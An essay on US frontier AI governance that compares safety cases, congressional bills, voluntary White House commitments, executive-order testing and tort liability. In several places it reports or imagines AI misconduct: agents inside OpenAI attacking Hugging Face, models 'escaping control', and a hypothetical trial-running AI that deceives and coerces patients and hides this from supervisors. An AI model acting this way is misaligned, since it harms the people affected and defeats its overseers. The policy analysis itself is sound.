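A safety case is weakest against a hazard that nobody has identified. Its writers usually break the claim "this system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims about particular hazards and support each with evidence. Strictly, this shows only that the system is acceptably safe with respect to those hazards. To support the wider claim, the writers must also show that they have missed no important hazard. They have the least evidence for this, and if they have missed one, the document will have no visible gap.

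Staff whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for risks too early. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

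Some safeguards work even when no one has identified the hazard. A model without internet access cannot attack an outside website, whatever might have caused it to try. A staged release limits how many people an unexpected fault can reach, and a developer that keeps control of the weights can withdraw the model. A sensible safety case would therefore rely partly on such safeguards. They also make the model less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to relax them as soon as the known hazards look manageable.

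### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Its main duties would apply to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These companies would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, but a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for it. An independent auditor would check every year whether each company had followed its framework.

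Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier. Unlike the Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safety work behind it were good enough. It would report to the company and the government simultaneously, at least every six months. The company would have fourteen days to say how it would respond to any recommended fixes, although the bill leaves the question of when corrective action is mandatory to later regulations. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

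Kolt had suggested a similar "regulatory market", in which private auditors compete to meet goals set by the government. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so methods can change as the models do. Fathom, another supporter, likes the competition among verifiers. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives lenient verifiers an advantage. The bill has conflict-of-interest rules to limit this, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. However, if a verifier missed an unforeseen danger, the government might find out only after a disaster, and the bill would protect the verifier from almost all lawsuits over that disaster.

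The verifiers would also look mainly for known dangers. The bill covers only "foreseeable and material" risks from a list much like California's. Heron's drug shortage could kill hundreds of people and still not be covered, because Heron would not be helping to make a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control. American verifiers would not have to look for that danger, although signatories to the European Code would.

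Senators negotiating an AI bill want a broader duty that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By mid-September 2026, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

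The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems. PolicySoup's summary of the act notes that developers might have to hand over code, weights and training data. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply. Developers would only have to take part in the testing to release a model, so one with alarming results could still go on sale. After the agent attacks of summer 2026, the two senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

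Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups made a similar request in September 2026, when they wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The next month, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that also give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

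### Licences and halts

A licensing law would require a developer to get permission before acting. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed one for general-purpose AI in 2023, to be run by an independent body. Such a law differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, some developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a weapon. A strict licensing law would have held those models back. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, they could have stayed on sale, because the Secretary must first find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

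Some people would require approval even earlier, before a large training run starts. A model can do damage before its release, as happened when agents running inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, and thieves can steal its weights. But before training there is no model to test. A regulator could check the company's security, its plans for containing the model, and results from smaller models, but it would have to guess what new abilities the model would have. It would do better to approve the run in stages and require the developer to stop for tests at agreed points.

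The strictest proposal is to halt development until somebody shows it is safe to continue. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public supported developing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.

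A halt would prevent every unforeseen harm from the models it stopped, which no other proposal can do, but it would do nothing about models already in use. It would also be hard to end, because people would have to agree that a model was safe before anyone had built it. Barrett and colleagues tested their method on the book's argument and found that, when uncertainty is this great, people may have to rely on structural and theoretical arguments instead of direct measurements. Support for a halt therefore depends on whether people find those arguments convincing, and those who don't will see no way to satisfy its supporters.

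### What counts as acceptable

Critics of proactive duties point out that nobody has agreed on how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act requires enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing both by size and probability. Suppose a model would bring $600 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $20 trillion. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model passes, but at 4% the loss is $800 billion and it fails. The cutoff is 3%, but no existing test can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, and the calculation leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of.

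Kolt proposes giving more weight to the worst cases. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that when people cannot assign probabilities to a catastrophe, they should sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This avoids false precision but gives little guidance, because the worst outcome may be a pandemic whether a developer releases a model that helps someone start one or withholds a model that would have helped stop one.

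Regulators can require a good deal of safety work without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Heron's developer did not need a national standard of acceptable risk to simulate the hospitals or limit the orders. The lack of a standard is a serious objection to licensing, where an official must approve or refuse, but a much weaker objection to requiring developers to search for dangers and fix those that are cheap to fix.

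### Capacity and delay

Even a well-drafted duty needs people who can tell good safety work from bad, and most of them work for the developers. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently expected a shortage. The largest companies would have to hire a verifier, but no sooner than a year after the government licensed one with room for a client. If no competent verifier came forward, they would never have to hire one. Government auditors would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers.

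A regulator would at least have only a handful of companies to understand. Kolt expects regulators to need their own AI, because human supervisors cannot keep up with systems that work so fast and in so many places. Such AI could help with routine checks. But Barrett and colleagues worry about AI-written safety documents that no person understands, and having another AI approve them would make that problem worse.

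The political resistance is mostly about delay. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want Congress to "smother American innovation" and that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page last listed the bill as still in committee.

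A model that could speed up medical research can't help patients while it waits for approval. Kolt accepts this and adds that heavy restrictions could also slow work on AI safety. But the proposals differ greatly in how much delay they would cause. The FRONTIER Act would slow companies down very little, because its verifiers would work alongside the company and would not approve each release. That also means a company could release a new model months before the next scheduled report on its safety. Under the European Code, the developer has to assess the risks before release, which takes longer if it leaves the work until the end. Heron's developer might have lost a few weeks to its simulations, which is far less harmful than a national drug shortage. A halt could delay models by years, and only a very high estimate of the danger would justify it.

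## The case for voluntary commitments

People who favour voluntary commitments often want developers to do much of the same safety work that supporters of legislation want, including tests before release and outside audits. They would rather companies promise this work than Congress require it. Since 2023, two politically opposed American administrations have collected such promises from mostly the same companies.

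Supporters think developers should take the lead because they know the technology best. In September 2026, after the latest set of promises, President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to "get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The developer's knowledge is an advantage when nobody has foreseen a harm. The engineers who run a model will probably be the first to see it do something strange, and if their safety plan is voluntary, they can rewrite it the same week.

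AI changes faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a House task force's AI report that was less than two years old. Companies can make voluntary commitments more quickly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by the end of September six companies had promised to stop their models from breaking into other systems.

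Supporters also worry about China. Trump describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On this view, a binding American rule would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

Vice President JD Vance has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the September promises "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks they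 leave questions open. Not everyone who signs such promises thinks they are enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower AI development, and said after signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

These reasons support involving developers in setting the rules more than they support having no binding rules. Knowledge prevents harm only if the people who have it can act on it, and Duball mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. The slowness of Congress is a reason to keep technical details out of statutes, as the FRONTIER Act does. In the competition with China, a month of testing delays a company equally whether a law or a promise requires it. A promise slows a company less than a law only if it requires less, or if the company can drop it after falling behind,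 which is probably when the public would most want the company to keep it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced commitments from seven companies. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September.

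The companies promised to test the security of their models, partly through independent experts, to guard against major risks such as biological and cyber threats. They also promised to prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) records. O'Brien and Miller reported that the companies would publish the flaws and risks of their technology, set up ways to report vulnerabilities, and use digital watermarks to help people recognise AI-made images. The companies also promised to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, though they would presumably have said they were doing that anyway.

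In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said companies had an "obligation" to ensure safety before release, though no statute required it. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use every means available to the federal government, but Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact plan for making a company keep its commitments.

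At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Nordot, they agreed to publish safety frameworks covering risks such as misuse by bad actors. They also promised safety work, including adversarial testing and setting thresholds for unacceptable risk. Most boldly, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

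The Seoul commitments made safety frameworks an industry norm. In 2023, the White House and the companies had agreed on particular activities, but in Seoul each company committed to deciding for itself which risks were severe and how much risk was too much. This matters for unforeseen harms because a company can add a new danger when it finds one, but it can also set a threshold that it expects its next model to stay under.

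### Government testing under Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Trump was due to sign an order on pre-release testing that month but cancelled the event on 21 May. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that he told journalists he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

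The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. Joining the scheme is voluntary, but companies evidently cared about the limit because they expected to take part, or expected trouble if they didn't.

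Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that the people who defend critical infrastructure can use the model early. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

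This is a sensible way to give defenders a head start on a known danger, but it does little to find unknown ones. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it were alarmingly good at biology or dangerous in a way nobody had thought of.

The testing framework also gives officials no power to act on a bad result, so a developer could learn that its model was dangerous and release it the next day. It might hesitate, though, because that same month the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before allowing them back. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days. She thinks that developers have probably cooperated because resisting would be worse for them.

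If she is right, developers can legally refuse the testing but feel pressure to agree to it. The government gets much of the cooperation that a law would give it. Developers avoid a formal licensing system but lose protections that usually come with one, such as a fixed deadline and a right of appeal.

### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

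Secrecy can be defended on the grounds that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that export-control rules have for decades combined published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. A company could tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government made its assessments.

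She wants the same for frontier models. The government would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum length of the review, and the reasons for any restriction. It would also let developers appeal, and release annual figures on the number of models reviewed and the outcomes. She also asks who chooses the organisations that get early access. About a hundred had it by August, under unpublished criteria. Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money, so officials who grant it privately are favouring some businesses over others, whether they mean to or not.

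The argument for secrecy doesn't apply to most of these requests. For example, an attacker gains very little from knowing that a review lasted 22 days. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House was worried about national security or simply did not want outside experts to comment.

The public has also lost some information. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. For supporters of disclosure first, this is close to the worst arrangement, because the government may now be learning a good deal about frontier models while outside researchers cannot check its conclusions or notice what its tests have missed.

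### The accord of September 2026

The newest promises cover more of how companies run themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The six were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this one. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.

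Each company promised four "layers" of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as use, and that ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed;
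- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer is better suited to unforeseen harms than much of the legislation. The companies agreed to monitor "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which leaves room for other risks, and their duty starts before release. If OpenAI's controls had worked this way in July, they might have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the companies added the words about hacking after the attack, so that part of the commitment responds to a known harm.

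The four promises cover safety work but don't commit companies to publishing anything. In 2023, companies said they would tell the public about their models' flaws, and in Seoul they said they would publish their frameworks. But under the new accord, the auditor reports to the board. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempted break-ins. The directors would hear about it and should have it fixed. If they postponed the fix until after the next release, nothing in the four layers would require anyone to tell the public.

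The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

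### Who would act on a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Courts usually enforce a constitution, but Duball found no announced way of enforcing the accord. When the December deadlines came out, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed them.

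The government has a body that follows the accord. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force met the companies in December and can embarrass one that falls behind, but it has announced no penalties. Asked what would happen when people used AI for harm, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for misleading consumers.

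Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, blamed competition between developers, whose unsafe decisions harm everyone else. He argued that only liability, regulation and a change in those incentives would reduce the harm. Such competition might lead even a sincere company to break its promise. If five companies delay a release to repair their controls and the sixth doesn't, the sixth may win their customers, whereas under a law all six would face the same penalty.

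Defenders reply that a joint promise reduces this pressure. Huang said developers were "moving together as one", and each company can now ask why a rival has not hired its auditor. Defenders can also point to restraint that no law required, since OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model". Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and said companies also need this freedom to improve safety.

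These replies have some force as long as the six companies trust one another and the public is watching. The public is watching. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But public pressure works on failures people can see, and the accord keeps the auditors' findings inside the companies. The White House is also harder to trust as a referee because Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

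### Turning promises into law

Many defenders see voluntary commitments as a first draft of legislation. Companies can try out a practice, drop what doesn't work, and show legislators what is feasible. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the June order's framework could also become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026) reports that some AI leaders fear this outcome.

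Safety frameworks are a good precedent for voluntary commitments. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish them, and by the end of 2025 California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. Because companies were already using such frameworks, the law was easier to write and it was harder for them to claim that compliance was impossible.

Voluntary commitments have a poor record of leading to law in Washington. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the 2023 promises as "an important bridge to government action." That October, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and three years after the first promises Congress had still not passed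 a general law on frontier models. Duball reports that Trump still opposes one, so the clause about codifying the accord seems optimistic for now.

The politics may change in 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their views on what AI regulation should look like, and Bill Gates has asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator. The White House's AI task force has commissioned a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability", from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days from mid-October to finish its own work, so its advice should arrive by about mid-February.

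By then, the six companies should have their minimum standards in place, and some of them may well be good enough to write into law. Legislators would first need to read the standards and see what the auditors found when testing them, but the companies have not yet promised to share either.

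## The case for relying on liability after harm

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. It would often compensate a person injured by an AI model, which none of the promises AI companies have made since 2023 would do. In the United States, a company already owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical harm or property damage, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Nobody has to list the ways of causing such harm in advance, because a court considers each case after the harm has happened.

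In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI, because making developers pay for the risks they create would correct the market failure Kolt describes. A regulator that writes a safety rule has to find the danger and choose the precaution. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to do both, and it knows its model better. It also has a reason to look for safeguards that don't exist yet, which a regulator can hardly require. Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules early, since the expectation of paying changes a company's behaviour.

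### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. If the family sues the developer for negligence, they must show that it owed the patient a duty of care and breached that duty by being careless. They must also show that the patient would have lived if the developer had been careful, and that its carelessness was closely enough connected to the death. They have to prove that their claim is more than 50% likely to be true. Carelessness alone is not enough to make someone liable. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*).

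The American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the Hand formula, a developer must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Strictly, only the loss that the precaution would prevent counts. Suppose testing the scheduling agent on emergency patients would cost $300,000, and without the test there is a 4% chance of a death for which a court would award $10 million. The expected loss is $400,000, so a developer would be negligent to skip the test if it would catch every error that could cause such a death. If the test would catch only half of these errors, it would prevent $200,000 of expected loss, and the developer could reasonably skip it.

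The formula works badly for a harm that nobody has thought of. Juries are supposed to judge the probability as a reasonable person would have judged it at the time, and a reasonable person would have put the probability of an unimagined harm close to zero. The family could reply that the missing precaution was open-ended testing, because a month of it would cost little compared with the harms it might reveal. This is a good argument, but they would then have to prove that the month of testing would have revealed this particular error.

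Negligence law also gives developers little reason to go beyond normal practice. Choi notes that the law would not expect a reasonable developer to use research that is not yet well established. Courts also usually ask narrow questions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether anyone needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, but not whether the developer should have released a model that nobody understood.

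Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already imposes it on people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous however careful people are. Frontier AI development might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to extend this rule to more activities. Courts also usually decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

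Choi has a different objection. Strict liability makes a company use what it knows about preventing harm, but if AI developers don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them. This is true of a model already on the market, but before release, a developer that cannot make its model safe can wait. Choi accepts that strict liability suits people who think AI is not ready for the public.

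### Where foreseeability causes trouble

Careless defendants are not liable for every harm they cause, because the rule of proximate cause excludes harms that are too remote or unforeseeable. The best-known American case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package of fireworks. The fireworks exploded, which led to the injury of a bystander some distance away, Helen Palsgraf. The court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should decide whether the harm was too remote. American states still disagree about which view to follow.

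Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable often depends on how generally it describes the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. The victims would say that developers know their models sometimes pursue goals in harmful ways, while the developer would say that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. Choi thinks the victims have the better argument, because the precise manner of an injury doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable. He is also unpersuaded by the defence that the model broke the chain of causation, since the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and courts sometimes use it to reject claims that they consider unfair. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging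 Face attack alleges that the attack was foreseeable, so it may show how one court applies the concept.

Liability has a fair chance of working when a foreseeable kind of harm happens in an unexpected way. For example, bad medical advice from a chatbot is a foreseeable kind of harm, even if it resulted from an attempt to make the chatbot warmer. Liability is much harder to establish for a wholly new kind of harm.

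*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes a rule to stop judges from dismissing claims too early. In states such as New York, a judge looks closely at the facts before deciding whether the defendant owed any duty. The maker of the hospital agent could say that the error came from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and the case might end before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent had caused personal injury, and if it had, the developer owed a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, could do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. Oregon's courts would change nothing, because they already presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable.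 Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability by pleading that a result was unpredictable, because they chose to make their systems opaque and autonomous. They could have used simpler models that people can understand, such as decision trees, but preferred accuracy and commercial success. This is partly right, but a decision tree cannot do what a frontier model does. Developers were therefore choosing whether to build the product at all, and courts in negligence cases seldom question that choice. The argument supports strict liability at least as well as it supports Abungu's more modest reform.

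Two other legal scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, have objected more generally that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries does not lead people to take extra precautions. Abungu replies that access to compensation also matters, and that the duty might encourage general caution, such as the use of more transparent models. The proposal is deliberately narrow and would not help the owners of the emptied bank accounts, because they lost only money.

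Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* focuses more on who could have foreseen the harm. Ordinary people expect an AI system that talks like a person to think like one, so they are bad at predicting its mistakes. Developers could predict many more of these mistakes by testing, but they have little incentive to test thoroughly or share the results. Rane cites, among other examples, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because it did not account for jaywalking. No pedestrian would expect a driver to have that problem, but the company could have tested for it.

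The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish system cards, so Rane overstates the secrecy by claiming that they publish no such tests. The paradox remains, because these companies still choose most of the tests. Negligence law reduces it somewhat, because liability can depend on what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. But the injured person then has to show which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and the company holds most of the evidence.

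### Making developers pay for near misses

Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $3 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $30 billion for the world but only $300 million, or 1% of its assets, for the company. Shareholders would therefore lose money on a $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though it would be well worth the price to the world. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) recounts how the economist Steven Shavell showed that companies disregard any liability above what they can pay. A start-up reaches that limit at much smaller losses.

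Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and a similar system with more ambitious goals might have waited for a chance to do far more damage.

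The patients would receive a total of $10 million in ordinary compensation. If the jury also found that using the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share, S:

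S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could ever compensate, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all compensable harms. A patient whose injury was half as closely linked to the catastrophe as the average would therefore receive $10 million instead of $20 million.

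The award must be larger if the near miss was unlikely. If the developer had only a one in ten chance of facing this lawsuit, a $2 billion penalty would have an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula can correct for this by lowering the expected compensable harm, CT, from $10 million to $1 million, which raises each patient's share to $200 million. But the total would then be $20 billion, roughly the figure *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses for what insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Weil accepts this limit. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten they probably could not deter the worst risks.

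Current law would not allow most of this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual harm. The clinical trial award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

The estimate of catastrophic risk is a bigger problem. If the jury thought the chance was 0.02%, each patient would get $2 million, and no test can yet reliably distinguish between the two figures. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a good reply to a regulator who has to decide how strict a rule should be, but a less convincing defence of taking billions of dollars from one company based on an estimate that another jury might have put ten times lower.

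The scheme could also reward companies for preventing small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, as Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He therefore wants the formula to give a lot of weight to the link between the two.

### Insurance, proof and delay

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to insolvency. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends it for some AI applications, and Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance for its model, or enough money from investors, could not release it. The requirement would take effect before any harm occurred, but it would do so by giving insurers much of the power of a licensing agency. Insurers would have to price harms for which they have no record of past claims.

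Proving what caused a harm can be difficult even when the defendant has plenty of money. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Several companies may have trained, modified and sold the system, and each can blame the others. Some harms are also too indirectly connected to a company's actions for any court to hold it liable. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model, which helps Chinese laboratories catch up and pushes a rival into a careless release. If the rival's system then hurts people, the victims cannot plausibly sue the first company.

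Small losses spread over many people may never reach court, as in Kolt's example of the flawed coding tool. Other widespread harms, such as election interference, may affect millions of people without causing any of them an injury that tort law recognises. Weil agrees that governments need other tools for these harms.

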